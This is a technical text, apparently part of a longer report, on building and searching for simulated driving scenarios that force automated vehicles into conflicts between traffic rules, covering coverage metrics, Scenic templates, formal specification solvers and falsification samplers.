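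Eight scenarios are not enough to cover 19 rules, although treating each rule as a switch would suggest they are. In the standard construction, each scenario would put nine or ten rules at stake on average. Ten rules make 45 pairs, and the ego's single choice cannot reveal which rule takes priority in each pair. Testers can accept combining many switches in one test because a fault shows up as a failure, and further tests can isolate its cause. But when two trajectories each break several rules, the ego still chooses one, whether or not anyone can interpret the choice.

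The usual argument for testing only pairs doesn't transfer well to rule conflicts. It is based on software failures, most of which involve one or two settings and very few of which involve more than six, according to Wu and colleagues. But people who compared trajectories for Helou and colleagues were often weighing several violations at once.

Covering arrays are more useful for varying the surroundings of a conflict. Combining the seven feasible rule pairs with four severity combinations and three road types gives 84 scenarios, or 76 without the impossible motorway cases. A covering array reduces this to 28, with each scenario still targeting one rule pair. Those 28 include every rule pair with every severity combination, every rule pair with every road type possible for it, and every severity combination with every road type.

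### Infeasible combinations

Testers call the motorway cases forbidden combinations. Serra and colleagues note that finding the smallest array becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Forbidding a combination can also make the array larger, because the remaining tests may be less efficient at covering the other combinations.

Forbidden combinations can imply other, unlisted ones. In the word-processor example, superscript and subscript cannot both be on, so if bold text also requires superscript, bold text can never be subscript. Similarly, a road type that allows only low speeds rules out any conflict that needs high ones. The earlier pedestrian example needs a speed above 40 km/h, so it cannot occur on a street where the ego never exceeds 30 km/h.

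A more dangerous problem is masking. In the nine font tests, italic red text appears only in a test that also turns on both superscript and subscript. That test cannot run, so the combination goes untested even though the table shows it as covered. Similarly, if a designer assumes weaker brakes than the simulated car has, the planned conflict doesn't occur, and everything else that only that scenario covered also goes untested. Designers should therefore check that each scenario forces a conflict before they calculate coverage.

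### Coverage in vehicle testing

*ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) applies constrained combinatorial testing to a driving system. Its small example has three kinds of weather, two road shapes and three manoeuvres. These make 21 pairs of values, but one pair, a left turn on a straight road, is impossible. Nine well-chosen scenarios can cover the other 20. All nine could still be free of rule conflicts, because a U-turn at a T-junction in the rain breaks no rule by itself.

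In the pedestrian example, the same road and manoeuvre force a conflict only at certain distances, so the layout alone does not determine whether the rules conflict. According to *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025), testers often use a covering array to choose ranges for parameters such as distance, then sample exact values at random. If the distance is equally likely to be anything up to 50 metres, only about 7% of the samples force the conflict. The 100 scenarios that Chang and colleagues selected for each of two traffic configurations include every manoeuvre and relative position on their list, but this coverage does not measure how many conflicts the scenarios contain.

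Designing a scenario around a particular rule works better than relying on chance. *TrafficSignBench* (2026), which tests compliance with road signs, notes that randomly placed traffic rarely tests the intended rule. For example, the posted limit may match the ego vehicle's default speed. The benchmark therefore releases a convoy just as the ego vehicle reaches a junction, or chooses a destination whose shortest route uses a prohibited road. This gives the ego vehicle an incentive to break a rule but doesn't force it to, since a longer legal route may still be open.

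Traffic-law coverage has the same limitation. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) splits each Chinese traffic law into the different ways of violating it. A law of the form "whenever a or b holds, c must hold" can be violated in two ways: a without c, or b without c. The tested laws could be violated in 82 ways, and no single run of the search found more than 27. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 82 were possible in the scenario. In one test, a car that had reached the stop line hesitated on yellow and then crossed on red. It broke two parts of the law, but it could have obeyed both by driving on promptly.

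Work on feature interactions comes closer to a search for conflicts. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, tested a system with separate features for cruise control, traffic signs, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. Cruise control might accelerate to follow the car ahead while the traffic-sign feature brakes for a light that is about to turn red. When the search targeted unsafe overrides of one feature by another in addition to the usual targets, it found more than twice as many interaction failures as searches for code coverage or failures alone. However, features can issue different commands without their rules conflicting. If one feature requests 40% braking and another 80%, braking at 80% may satisfy both. The interactions in Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), *Automatic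 Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, are further from rule conflicts because they occur between self-driving cars.

The closest existing measure is weight coverage. *A Mutation-based Approach for Assessing Weight Coverage of a Path Planner* (2019) counts a weight as covered if changing it changes the planner's chosen path in some scenario. The same idea works for priorities. A scenario covers a pair of rules if swapping their ranks changes the best trajectory, as it does for the line and braking rules in the example of the fallen rider. But covering each weight separately is a weak test, because a planner's comfort weight could be covered even if no scenario makes the planner trade comfort against the speed limit.

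### A coverage report for the five rules

Suppose a team builds 60 scenarios that include every manoeuvre on its list and all three road types, then tests them for forced conflicts. In 11 scenarios the ego can obey every rule, and in 6 there is a rule it cannot obey even when that rule is considered alone. Another 3 put a lorry behind the ego on an open road, which forces a conflict among three rules, although the ego can obey any two of them together. The remaining 40 force a conflict between at least one pair of rules.

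| Feasible pair | Scenarios | Severity combinations | Road types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision and lane | 22 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Collision and correct side | 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Collision and speed limit | 0 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Collision and goal | 0 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| Lane and goal | 11 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Correct side and goal | 2 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Speed limit and goal | 7 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 |

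The scenario counts add up to 46 because six scenarios appear in two rows. If the ego can avoid a collision only by crossing to the wrong side of the road, it also has to leave its lane, so the 4 scenarios in the second row are among the 22 in the first. The 2 scenarios about correct side and goal are likewise among the 11 about lane and goal.

The set covers all the manoeuvres but only 5 of the 7 feasible pairs (71%). It also covers 11 of the 28 severity combinations (39%), 10 of the 19 combinations of pair and road type (53%) and one of the 7 three-way conflicts. The report should also list the three pairs the team ruled out and its reasons, because counting those impossible pairs would lower pair coverage to 50%.

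More scenarios that set the collision rule against the lane rule would add little unless they covered the missing severity combination or road type. The team would do better to build the single-lane tunnel and the crowded street. The team also has only 2 of the 15 possible two-against-one choices, and in both the ego must break either the lane and correct-side rules together or one other rule. The ego can never enter the wrong side without leaving its lane, so the team can estimate how much the correct side matters only by comparing these scenarios with ones where the ego would break the lane rule alone.

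## Building driving scenarios from templates and programs

The team in the last example still has to build a single-lane tunnel and a crowded street. It needs each conflict at several severities and on several types of road, and drawing every version by hand is slow. A template saves most of that work. The designer specifies whatever creates the conflict and leaves the rest blank for a computer to fill in at random.

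### From a road layout to a sampled scenario

The designer of a template chooses a road layout, places the other road users relative to the ego vehicle, gives each a behaviour, and leaves some values as ranges. A computer then draws a value from each range and runs the resulting scenario in a simulator.

*Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a programming language for building driving scenarios. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenarios rather than a single one. The word "Car" puts a car at a random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic. Adding "20 to 40 metres ahead of the ego" changes its position but not its direction. Behaviours run step by step during the simulation and can depend on what other agents do, so a parked car can wait until the ego is 15 metres away and then pull out. Designers can also require a condition to hold always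 or eventually, as in temporal logic. If a simulation breaks a requirement, Scenic rejects it and draws another.

In words, a program for the earlier pedestrian example could run as follows:

1. Choose a straight two-way street with one 3.5-metre lane in each direction.
2. Start the ego in the middle of its lane at a steady 15 m/s.
3. Park a van beside the lane, 100 metres ahead.
4. Put a pedestrian behind the van, out of the ego's sight.
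5. When the ego is D metres away, have the pedestrian walk 1 metre at 1.5 m/s, come into view in the ego's path and stand still.
6. Draw D from the range 15 to 60 metres.
7. Hand over the controls when the pedestrian comes into view.

D determines whether the conflict occurs. The pedestrian walks unseen for 0.67 seconds while the ego covers 10 metres, so the pedestrian appears D − 10 metres ahead. The conflict exists only if this distance is between 10.4 and 14.1 metres, so D must lie between 20.4 and 24.1 metres, which is only about 8% of its range.

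Narrowing the range would solve the problem for a speed of 15 m/s but not for others. If the ego's speed v also varies, the program can draw a fraction f between 0 and 1 and compute

D = 1.36v + f (v²/16 − 0.69v)

The first term is the distance the ego covers during the pedestrian's hidden walk and its own sidestep, and the bracket is the width of the conflict band. If v is above about 11 m/s, every draw then forces the conflict under the earlier assumptions about braking and steering.

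Varying another parameter can undo this, even over a range that looks harmless. If the walking speed varied between 1 and 3 m/s, the point where the pedestrian appears would shift by up to 10 metres with the ego driving at 15 m/s, more than twice the width of the band. A smaller problem is that Scenic by default rejects scenes with objects the ego cannot see, so the designer has to switch that check off for the pedestrian behind the van.

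### A generator with a million combinations

Chang and colleagues automate writing Scenic programs. Their benchmark combines scenarios with 19 formalised rules and a priority order. Two rules forbid collisions, one with vehicles and one with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Five set minimum distances, two set a minimum time to collision, and one requires the ego vehicle to slow down when approaching a vulnerable road user. Six cover the drivable area, the correct side of the road, the speed limit, lane keeping, lane centring and progress towards the destination. The last three concern passenger comfort.

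The violation scores are designed more carefully than a plain STL robustness. The score for hitting a pedestrian is the kinetic energy the car loses plus the energy the pedestrian gains. The score for leaving the drivable area is the area of the car that is outside, plus the square of the car's distance from the road. The distance term is needed because the area stops growing once the whole car is off the road.

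The rules fall into seven groups. The default order puts safety-critical rules first, followed by road compliance, safety-enhancing rules, predictability to other road users and precautionary measures, with progress and comfort at the bottom. Users reorder the groups instead of single rules. For an ambulance on duty, they might put progress above road compliance. Seven groups have 5,040 strict orders, few enough for a computer to search in full.

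The scenario generator takes only a map, a manoeuvre for the ego vehicle, and the type, manoeuvre and relative position of each other agent, and it outputs a Scenic program. Vehicles have five possible manoeuvres, such as turning left or changing lane, and six possible positions relative to the ego vehicle, such as behind it or in an opposing lane. Pedestrians either cross the street or walk along the pavement. With up to three other agents, there are over a million combinations.

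To choose among them, Chang and colleagues write each scenario as a list of attributes and count the attributes on which two lists differ (the Hamming distance). The order in which the other agents are listed doesn't matter. Suppose the ego goes straight in two scenarios. The first lists a car ahead following its lane, then an oncoming car turning left. The second lists an oncoming car turning left, then a car ahead changing lane. The lists differ in four places as written, but in only one after swapping the two cars in one list, so the distance is 1.

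K-center selection then repeatedly adds the scenario farthest from everything chosen so far. With two other vehicles and a pedestrian, there are 3,232 feasible lists of seven attributes. The procedure picked 100, and every remaining list is within distance 2 of its nearest pick. Without the pedestrian, it picked 100 of 1,616, again with a maximum distance of 2. The picks include every combination of manoeuvre and relative position for the other vehicles. A language model turned collision reports into code for another 27 scenarios.

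This is good coverage of traffic situations, but a distance of 2 is large for studying which rules conflict. Changing a pedestrian from crossing the street to walking along the pavement is a distance of 1, but removes the conflict between avoiding the pedestrian and staying in lane. A distance of 2 is enough to replace an oncoming car that turns across the ego's path with a car following behind. A rule pair could therefore be missing from all 200 selected scenarios without affecting the coverage figures. Researchers who want to learn priorities could instead test the candidates for forced conflicts first, then use k-center selection within each rule pair to vary the surroundings.

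### Tempting the ego to break a rule

*TrafficSignBench* starts from the rules, covering 34 road signs in 29 types of scenario and placing them on fragments of Moscow's real street map. The prohibited short cuts mentioned earlier come from 6,507 fragments in which a short route and a longer one lead to the same destination. Besides the convoys at junctions, the benchmark includes pedestrians who arrive at crossings late or in successive groups, so the ego vehicle may drive on too early.

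Most of these scenarios set a rule against progress rather than against another rule, and the ego vehicle can usually obey the sign and still reach its destination. The best planner with direct access to the signs did both in 80.0% of the test scenarios, so at least that share do not force a choice between the two. The benchmark's stated limitations include its focus on one target rule at a time.

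The violations are also weak evidence about priorities. On the routing scenarios, no standard planner both obeyed the sign and reached its destination in more than 1.1% of runs. But those planners had no explicit information about the signs, so their violations don't show that they ranked obeying a no-entry sign below keeping the journey short.

A deadline would turn the detour into a conflict between rules. Suppose the prohibited route is 300 metres long, the legal one is 700 metres, the limit is 50 km/h and the ego must arrive within 40 seconds. The legal route takes at least 50 seconds at the limit. The ego can ignore the sign, average 63 km/h on the legal route or arrive late, and each option breaks exactly one rule. The benchmark's maps would suit this well, because the designer would only have to add the deadline.

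### Starting from a specification

A template leaves the outcome partly to chance. Researchers can instead specify what must happen and have a solver compute trajectories that meet those requirements. Much of this work is part of CommonRoad, an open-source framework of maps, traffic scenarios and testing tools.

In *Synthesizing Traffic Scenarios from Formal Specifications for Testing Automated Vehicles*, Klischat and Althoff describe a scenario as a sequence of scenes. Each scene is a set of conditions, such as "vehicle 2 is behind vehicle 0" or "vehicle 1 is in the left lane", with limits on how long it lasts. They formulate this as an optimisation problem. A solver finds when each scene changes to the next and how all vehicles move along the road, then works out their sideways motion. If it finds no solution, a two-step check shows whether the conditions contradict each other or the vehicles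 physically cannot meet them.

For a motorway merge, the method produced scenarios for 71 of 120 specifications, taking 0.21 seconds on average. Most failures involved overtaking manoeuvres that would not fit into the time available. For a T-junction, it solved all 557 specifications, taking an average of 2.29 seconds each.

This check can test for forced conflicts only if the designer fixes the other vehicles' trajectories before testing the ego. Otherwise the solver moves every vehicle, so if the designer asks for an ego that obeys all the rules while a lorry closes in from behind, the solver may slow the lorry down. Klischat and Althoff also suggest including an ego in the specification and deleting it from the finished scenario, which leaves room for the vehicle under test. If the deleted ego obeyed every rule, the scenario cannot be a dilemma.

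Solving time grows quickly with the number of vehicles and the length of the scenario. In *Synthesizing Traffic Scenarios from Formal Specifications Using Reachability Analysis*, Finkeldei and Althoff (2023) first compute the set of states each vehicle could reach while meeting the specification, then search for a trajectory inside those sets. For six vehicles at a T-junction, this cut the time 264-fold, from 3.09 seconds to 11.7 milliseconds. The approach should also handle rules that the older method cannot express as linear constraints, such as keeping a safe distance.

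To run quickly, the method uses a rule of thumb to divide any stretch of road that two vehicles could both occupy, so the computed sets are too small. An empty set therefore doesn't prove that a specification is impossible, whereas it would with the oversized sets that Irani Liu and Althoff use. The implementation handles "and" and "always" but not "or" or "eventually". Its vehicles only move forwards along their routes, so it could not represent the swerve in the pedestrian example.

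Pedestrians are often missing from formal scenario languages. Wang, Xu and Ji (2024) observe in *Traffic Scenario Logic* that most formal methods cover only motorways or very simple intersections. Their logic handles a broad range of urban roads but does not include pedestrians.

### Cost, control and variety

| | Hand-built | Template | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Work for every scenario | Work for every template, plus simulation time for samples that miss the conflict | Work for every specification, plus milliseconds to seconds of computing |
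| Control | Complete | Firm on the layout, loose on the outcome unless the ranges are tied together | Firm on the order and position of vehicles |
| Variety | Limited to what the designer thinks of | Many numbers, few situations | Many situations, if a program also writes the specifications |

Klischat and Althoff got the hundreds of specifications in the last entry by starting from one hand-made scene per map and having a program list the ways it could develop. The program listed orders of vehicles, but a search for rule conflicts would have to list pairs of rules, which none of these generators does.

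Researchers can also take scenarios from recorded traffic, but test drives are expensive and record few situations that challenge a planner (Klischat, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Scenario Factory*). *Scenario Factory 2.0* (Finkeldei, Thees and colleagues, 2025) adds that researchers can control recordings only by selecting from them. It rates scenarios from learned models as realistic but hard to control, and scenarios from specifications as controllable but sometimes unrealistic.

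Their tool lets users chain the methods. In one demonstration, they download maps of the area around their campus, fill the roads with random traffic and pick a scene in which a car ahead slows to turn right. The time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is 2.42 seconds. Adjusting the ego's initial speed lowers it to 0.17 seconds, and rerunning the scene with simulated human drivers gives a compromise of 0.87 seconds.

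A more critical scenario is not necessarily a better dilemma. With 0.17 seconds to collision, a following car that brakes at 8 m/s² avoids the crash only if the closing speed is below 2.7 m/s, assuming the car ahead holds its speed. Swerving at 5 m/s² would move the following car 7 centimetres sideways before impact. At higher closing speeds the car cannot avoid the crash, so the scenario fails the requirement that each rule can be satisfied on its own.

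Building scenarios by hand is probably still the best choice for a study that asks people to judge a few dozen of them, because the designer can check each conflict individually. Templates and specifications become worth the effort when the study needs hundreds.

### When the conflict fails to appear

The most common problem with a template is probably that the agents never meet. The sample program in Chang and colleagues' paper starts a pedestrian 8 metres to one side of the ego and 5 to 15 metres ahead, walking at 1 to 3 m/s. The ego's target speed is 6 to 11 m/s. If the ego starts at that speed and the program samples all values uniformly, the ego passes before the pedestrian reaches its path in more than 99% of samples. If the ego started from rest, they would meet more often, but at lower speeds.

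Better timing alone would not create the dilemma either, because the ego's target speed never exceeds the roughly 11 m/s that the conflict needs. The program reasonably tests everyday driving, as intended, but it would not show whether a driver puts avoiding the pedestrian above staying in the lane.

Triggers solve the timing problem by making other actors wait for the ego, as with the pedestrian behind the van and the convoy in *TrafficSignBench*. A useful backup is a Scenic requirement that rejects runs in which the ego and the other actor never come within a certain distance of each other, although every rejected run uses simulation time.

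The ego's default behaviour can also avoid the conflict. In the same sample program, the ego brakes for anything in its lane within 6 to 10 metres and is not programmed to swerve. A designer who previews scenarios with this ego will see stops and collisions but no lane departures, and could wrongly conclude that the ego could not have swerved.

The problem is worse when a generator computes the ego's trajectory together with everyone else's. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, show this for diffusion models, which generate traffic by refining random noise. In their example, another car should cut in sharply ahead of the ego. The optimisation also includes terms for the ego's safety, and the easiest way to satisfy them is to move the other car back, which cancels the cut-in. They avoid this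 by computing the cut-in against an ego that does not react, fixing it, and then computing the ego's response.

Zeng and colleagues want the ego vehicle to have a legitimate response, so that a failure can be attributed to the planner. Someone building a dilemma could keep the two stages but change the second to require that at least one response avoids the collision and that every such response breaks another rule.

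Finally, one template can produce a thousand near-copies. The 29,000 scenarios in *TrafficSignBench* are ten variants of each of 2,900 maps with signs. A thousand runs of the pedestrian program would all set the same two rules against each other on much the same street. Near-copies have some use, because different draws within the conflict band show how severity affects the choice. But if some are used to fit a priority order and others to test it, the order can look better tested than it is. *TrafficSignBench* avoids a similar problem in training planners by dividing its maps into training and test sets before it places any signs. With templates, the equivalent precaution is to keep all the samples from one template in the same set.

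## Searching for parameters that force traffic rules into conflict

A short formula gives the conflict band in the earlier pedestrian example. Most scenarios have no such formula because the outcome depends on how several road users react to one another. Parameters can be sampled at random instead, but most runs then produce no conflict. In the pedestrian example, about 6.7% of distances between 5 and 60 metres fall in the conflict band. If a conflict required three independent conditions, each this rare, about 0.03% of samples would meet all three. At 20 seconds per simulation, that is one conflict every 19 hours on average.

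Vehicle testers also have trouble finding rare failures, and they use falsification to find them faster. Falsification searches for violations, so it has to be adapted to search for forced conflicts.

### The falsification loop

A tester usually picks some inputs and checks whether the system meets its specification. Falsification, as *D4+* (2025) explains, sets out to find an input for which it doesn't. The most common method is to minimise robustness. ScenicRules' *Falsification of Driving Systems*, a software guide, describes the loop in four steps:

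1. A sampler picks values for the scenario parameters.
2. A simulator runs the scenario, with the driving system under test as the ego.
3. A program scores the resulting trajectory on every rule.
4. The sampler uses the scores to pick the next values.

Random and Halton samplers skip the last step. Halton samplers follow a fixed sequence of points that covers the range more evenly than random sampling. Both kinds find fewer violations but give a fairer estimate of how common violations are, because they don't target them.

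A cross-entropy sampler shifts towards parameter values that have already produced violations. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) starts from a version that divides each parameter's range into equal buckets and samples more often from those that have yielded violations. The sampler can settle on one cluster of failures and never sample elsewhere.

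Their multi-armed bandit sampler adds a bonus for neglected buckets. The name comes from a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines while still earning money. For a single rule, each bucket gets the value

Q = p + √(2 ln t / n)

where p is the share of the bucket's samples that produced a violation, n is the number of samples from the bucket, and t is the number of samples so far. The sampler draws next from the bucket with the highest Q. After 20 samples, a bucket with 8 violations in 10 visits has a Q of 0.80 + 0.77 = 1.57. A bucket with no violations in 2 visits has a Q of 1.73, so the sampler goes there next.

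Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far. The model predicts a score for every untried setting and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and the sampler picks a setting that could plausibly score very low. This method suits slow simulations with few parameters. Evolutionary search keeps a population of scenarios, then mutates and recombines the best ones. It handles many kinds of parameter at once, but usually needs more runs.

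Viswanadha and colleagues compared three samplers on seven driving scenarios, with 30 minutes of simulation for each. The bandit sampler found more violations than Halton sampling and slightly fewer than cross-entropy, but its samples were more varied than those of cross-entropy. That variety probably makes the bandit sampler a better choice than cross-entropy for building a set of dilemmas.

These samplers draw evenly within each bucket, so bucket size limits how often they can hit the conflict band. Five buckets split the range from 5 to 60 metres into 11-metre intervals, and the whole conflict band falls in the first. A sampler that drew only from that bucket would hit the band 33% of the time, five times as often as random sampling. A higher rate would require narrower buckets.

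The search objective is a larger problem. A search that minimises the robustness of the collision rule will move towards 5 metres, where the collision is worst. But nobody could avoid the pedestrian below 10.4 metres, so the search would overshoot the conflict band.

### Ranking violations by priority

With several rules, the search also needs a way to decide which of two bad runs is worse. Viswanadha and colleagues use a rulebook for this, but reverse the usual comparison so that the worst run ranks highest. The sampler keeps the highest-ranked runs found so far. If the rulebook doesn't rank two runs against each other, the sampler keeps both.

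They tested this at a simulated crossroads with five other vehicles, where the ego vehicle had to stay at least 5 metres from each. When they gave the five distance rules a priority order, the search found runs that broke four of them, or all five with several simulators running in parallel. With no order, it found runs that broke three, or four in parallel. When they merged the rules into a single target that counted only runs breaking all five, a cross-entropy search found none. The order helps because it also rewards runs that break only some of the rules.

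The rulebook is an input to the search, so researchers who want to learn priorities would have to assume some first. The search would then favour scenarios that violate the rules assumed to rank highest. Leaving the rules unranked avoids that bias but makes the search somewhat slower.

Chang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS*, let the priorities change during a run. In their simplest scenario, an obstruction blocks the ego vehicle's lane. While the vehicle is far away, staying on its side of the centreline ranks above avoiding the obstruction. The ranking reverses when the vehicle comes within a set distance, and the obstruction rule is dropped once the vehicle has passed. Chang and colleagues divide each run into segments where the priorities change and give each segment its own sampler.

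They also fix a weakness in the bandit sampler, which discards what it has learned whenever a new run outranks the old ones. Suppose one run breaks the lower four of five strictly ranked rules and a later run breaks only the top one. The old sampler discards what it learned from the first run, while the new one gives the runs values of 15 and 16 and learns from both, which helps it find runs that break all five rules. The new sampler found more severe violations on average than the old one in eight of ten segments.

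One of their scenarios shows why a fixed order can fail. A household robot must fetch documents from a bedroom while keeping its distance from a person there. The person then moves to the living room, and the robot must bring them the documents. No single rulebook can contain both "stay away from the person" and "approach the person". Fitting one order to the whole run would average two different sets of priorities.

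The obstruction scenario is a weaker example of rule conflict than Chang, Xu and colleagues suggest. A car with room to brake can stop behind the obstruction, which both avoids it and obeys the traffic rules, though they write that the ego cannot do both. The conflict appears only with a third rule, such as reaching a destination on time, and their rulebook for this scenario has no such rule. Every run broke a rule in the segment near the obstruction because the ego tried to drive round it.

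### What the ScenicRules search found

Chang and colleagues used bandit sampling to test two driving agents on the ScenicRules benchmark. One is a rule-based planner that follows a given path, and the other is a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). They ran each agent on 30 samples of each scenario, using the 200 everyday scenarios described earlier and 27 based on collision reports. That makes 13,620 runs, or about 76 hours at 20 seconds each.

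They grade each run by its error value, the sum of the power-of-two weights described earlier for the rules it breaks. For example, in a rulebook with "no collision" at the top, one rule below it, and two unranked clearance rules at the bottom, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. A run that collides and also passes too close on the right has an error value of 8 + 1 = 9. Breaking all four rules would give 14, so the normalised value is 9/14, or 0.64. The error value ignores severity, so a scrape at walking pace counts as much as a fatal crash.

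| Scenarios | Agent | Mean error value | Runs that broke a rule | Distinct combinations of broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, no pedestrians | Rule-based | 0.127 | 76.6% | 168 |
| Everyday, no pedestrians | Learned | 0.134 | 96.9% | 205 |
| Everyday, with pedestrians | Rule-based | 0.124 | 86.4% | 291 |
| Everyday, with pedestrians | Learned | 0.161 | 97.7% | 350 |
| Near-accident, no pedestrians or cyclists | Rule-based | 0.470 | 99.3% | 144 |
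| Near-accident, no pedestrians or cyclists | Learned | 0.252 | 96.5% | 100 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Rule-based | 0.265 | 98.0% | 32 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Learned | 0.105 | 92.7% | 40 |

These are good results for a benchmark meant to expose failures, but they are weak evidence of how many scenarios are dilemmas. This is because a run counts if the ego vehicle breaks any rule, even one on lane centring or smooth acceleration, whether or not it could have avoided doing so.

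Many of the hundreds of combinations probably reflect overlap among rules, though Chang and colleagues interpret them as evidence of trade-offs. In the run described earlier where the ego fails to yield and collides, it also breaks the rules on front clearance and time to collision. A car that drives into another can hardly avoid breaking those two rules, and the ego gained nothing in exchange.

Driving systems also break rules often enough that bad driving should be the default explanation for a violation. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports on 20 systems that drove on real roads among virtual traffic in a Chinese competition. Of these, 85% made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, and more than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority. The course seems unlikely to have forced so many of them to break the rules.

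Replaying each violation with the other agent would be a first filter that takes little compute. If either agent obeys every rule under the same parameters, the scenario is not a dilemma. If both break a rule, the scenario needs a proper test.

### Searching through traffic law

LawBreaker, a search program by Sun and colleagues, uses a list of ways to violate each traffic law. For every item still on the list, the program keeps the scenario that came closest to producing that violation. It mutates and recombines these scenarios to make the next generation, and crosses an item off once a scenario produces it. Sun and colleagues tested two versions of Apollo, Baidu's driving system, and found violations of 14 laws. An accident also occurred in 173 of the tests.

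In six comparisons, each averaging four searches of 420 tests, LawBreaker found only 0.75 to 4.75 more of the 82 listed violations than random generation did. The list may be the more useful idea. For a conflict search, it would hold pairs of rules instead of ways to break one law. For each uncovered pair, the program would store the test that came closest to covering it and generate new tests from it, so that an easy pair such as collision and lane could not take up all the tests.

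Some of the violations LawBreaker found may already be rule conflicts. In one, the light turns green but a stationary vehicle blocks the way, and Apollo waits behind it. Sun and colleagues expected Apollo to overtake, so they count the wait as inefficient driving and a violation of the traffic-light law. But if Apollo could only pass by crossing a solid line, it would have had to break one law or the other. The violation log does not show whether Apollo had a legal way past.

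More recent searches mainly find more violations. *ROMAN* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) produced violations of all 81 clauses of Chinese traffic law tested. On two-way roads with junctions, its average violation count was 56% higher than LawBreaker's. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (2026) describes a search that triggered violations of all ten Chinese and US laws selected.

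ROMAN also weights the laws, but these weights are not priorities. A language model rates each violation from 0 to 4 for severity and from 0 to 4 for how often it occurs, and the weight is the product divided by 4. A catastrophic but rare violation, rated 4 and 1, therefore gets the same weight as a minor but very common one, rated 1 and 4. That is a reasonable way to allocate testing effort, but a driver who had to commit one of the two violations should prefer the minor one.

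### Turning falsification into a conflict search

To look for conflicts, the search needs an outer loop over scenario parameters and an inner planner that tries to obey the rules. For two rules, A and B, each round could go as follows:

1. The sampler picks a set of parameters.
2. The simulator runs the scenario and records how the other road users move.
3. The planner looks for a trajectory that obeys A, with B switched off.
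4. The planner looks for a trajectory that obeys B, with A switched off.
5. The planner looks for a trajectory that obeys both.
6. If steps 3 and 4 succeed and step 5 fails, the program keeps the scenario and the two trajectories it found.
7. The sampler gets a score for how close the scenario came to a conflict and uses it to pick the next parameters.

The other rules should stay active throughout, so that the final choice is only between A and B. People can later compare the two saved trajectories.

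A simple score is the smallest of three numbers: the best robustness for rule A alone, the best for rule B alone, and the best joint robustness with its sign reversed. The score is positive only if the scenario forces a conflict.

In the pedestrian scenario at 15 m/s, the robustness of the collision rule is the spare distance, either ahead of the car if it brakes or beside it if it swerves. The robustness of the lane rule is the distance to the line, which starts at 0.85 metres. If the sampler picks a pedestrian distance of 12 metres, the car needs 2.1 metres more than that to stop. A full swerve moves it 1.6 metres sideways by the time it reaches the pedestrian, 0.4 more than it needs, so it can obey the collision rule alone. It can obey the lane rule alone by driving straight on. The best compromise is a sidestep of just over a metre, which leaves the car about 0.18 metres short of clearing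 the pedestrian and the same distance over the line, so the score is 0.18 and the program keeps the scenario.

| Pedestrian distance (m) | Best for collision rule alone | Best for lane rule alone | Best for both together | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.49 | 0.85 | −0.49 | −0.49 | Rejected: nobody could avoid the collision |
| 12 | 0.40 | 0.85 | −0.18 | 0.18 | Kept |
| 30 | 15.9 | 0.85 | 0.85 | −0.85 | Rejected: the car can stop in its lane |

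The table does not show that this score is exactly −0.85 at every distance above about 15 metres, because the lane margin is the smallest number there. The score therefore gives the sampler no information about which way to move across 82% of the range. A better guide is the most spare distance the car can achieve without leaving its lane. It falls steadily from 46 metres, when the pedestrian is 60 metres away, to zero at the edge of the conflict band. The search can minimise this spare distance while requiring that the collision rule remain achievable on its own.

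The planner can enforce a rule as a hard limit or add a penalty for breaking it. *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets* (2023) suggests hard limits for rules such as traffic lights but a penalty for failing to keep a safe distance, because another car may cut in illegally and make that distance impossible to keep. A penalty makes sense for an ordinary planner because the car still needs a plan when this happens. In a conflict search, the tests of each rule on its own need hard limits, so that a scenario fails if any rule is impossible to follow even alone.

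The search time depends mostly on whether the planner runs in a full simulator or uses a simple model of the car's motion. In a full simulator, trying 200 trajectories for each of the three tests, at 20 seconds per trajectory, would take 3 hours and 20 minutes for one set of parameters and 1,000 hours for 300 sets. With a simple model, the planner might need one second per test, and the same search would take under two hours, mostly for the 300 simulations in step 2. This shortcut is valid only if the other road users would move the same way whatever the ego did. If they react to it, the program has to rerun the kept scenarios in the simulator with each saved trajectory.

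### When the inner planner is weak

The program keeps a false dilemma if the planner fails to find a trajectory that obeys both rules, and it discards a real one if the planner fails to find a trajectory that obeys one rule. False dilemmas matter more because scenarios where both rules can be obeyed are much more common than real dilemmas.

Suppose the program draws 1,000 pedestrian distances at random between 5 and 60 metres. About 67 force a conflict between the rules, 98 make the collision unavoidable, and 835 let the ego vehicle obey both rules. If the planner fails to find a solution in 5% of those 835 cases but makes no other mistakes, it will label 42 of them as conflicts. The program will then keep 109 scenarios, 39% of which are not real conflicts.

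A guided search can make this worse. The sampler gets a reward whenever the planner fails to obey both rules, so it will favor parameters where the planner is weakest. If the planner handles tight curves badly, the search will produce many scenarios with tight curves.

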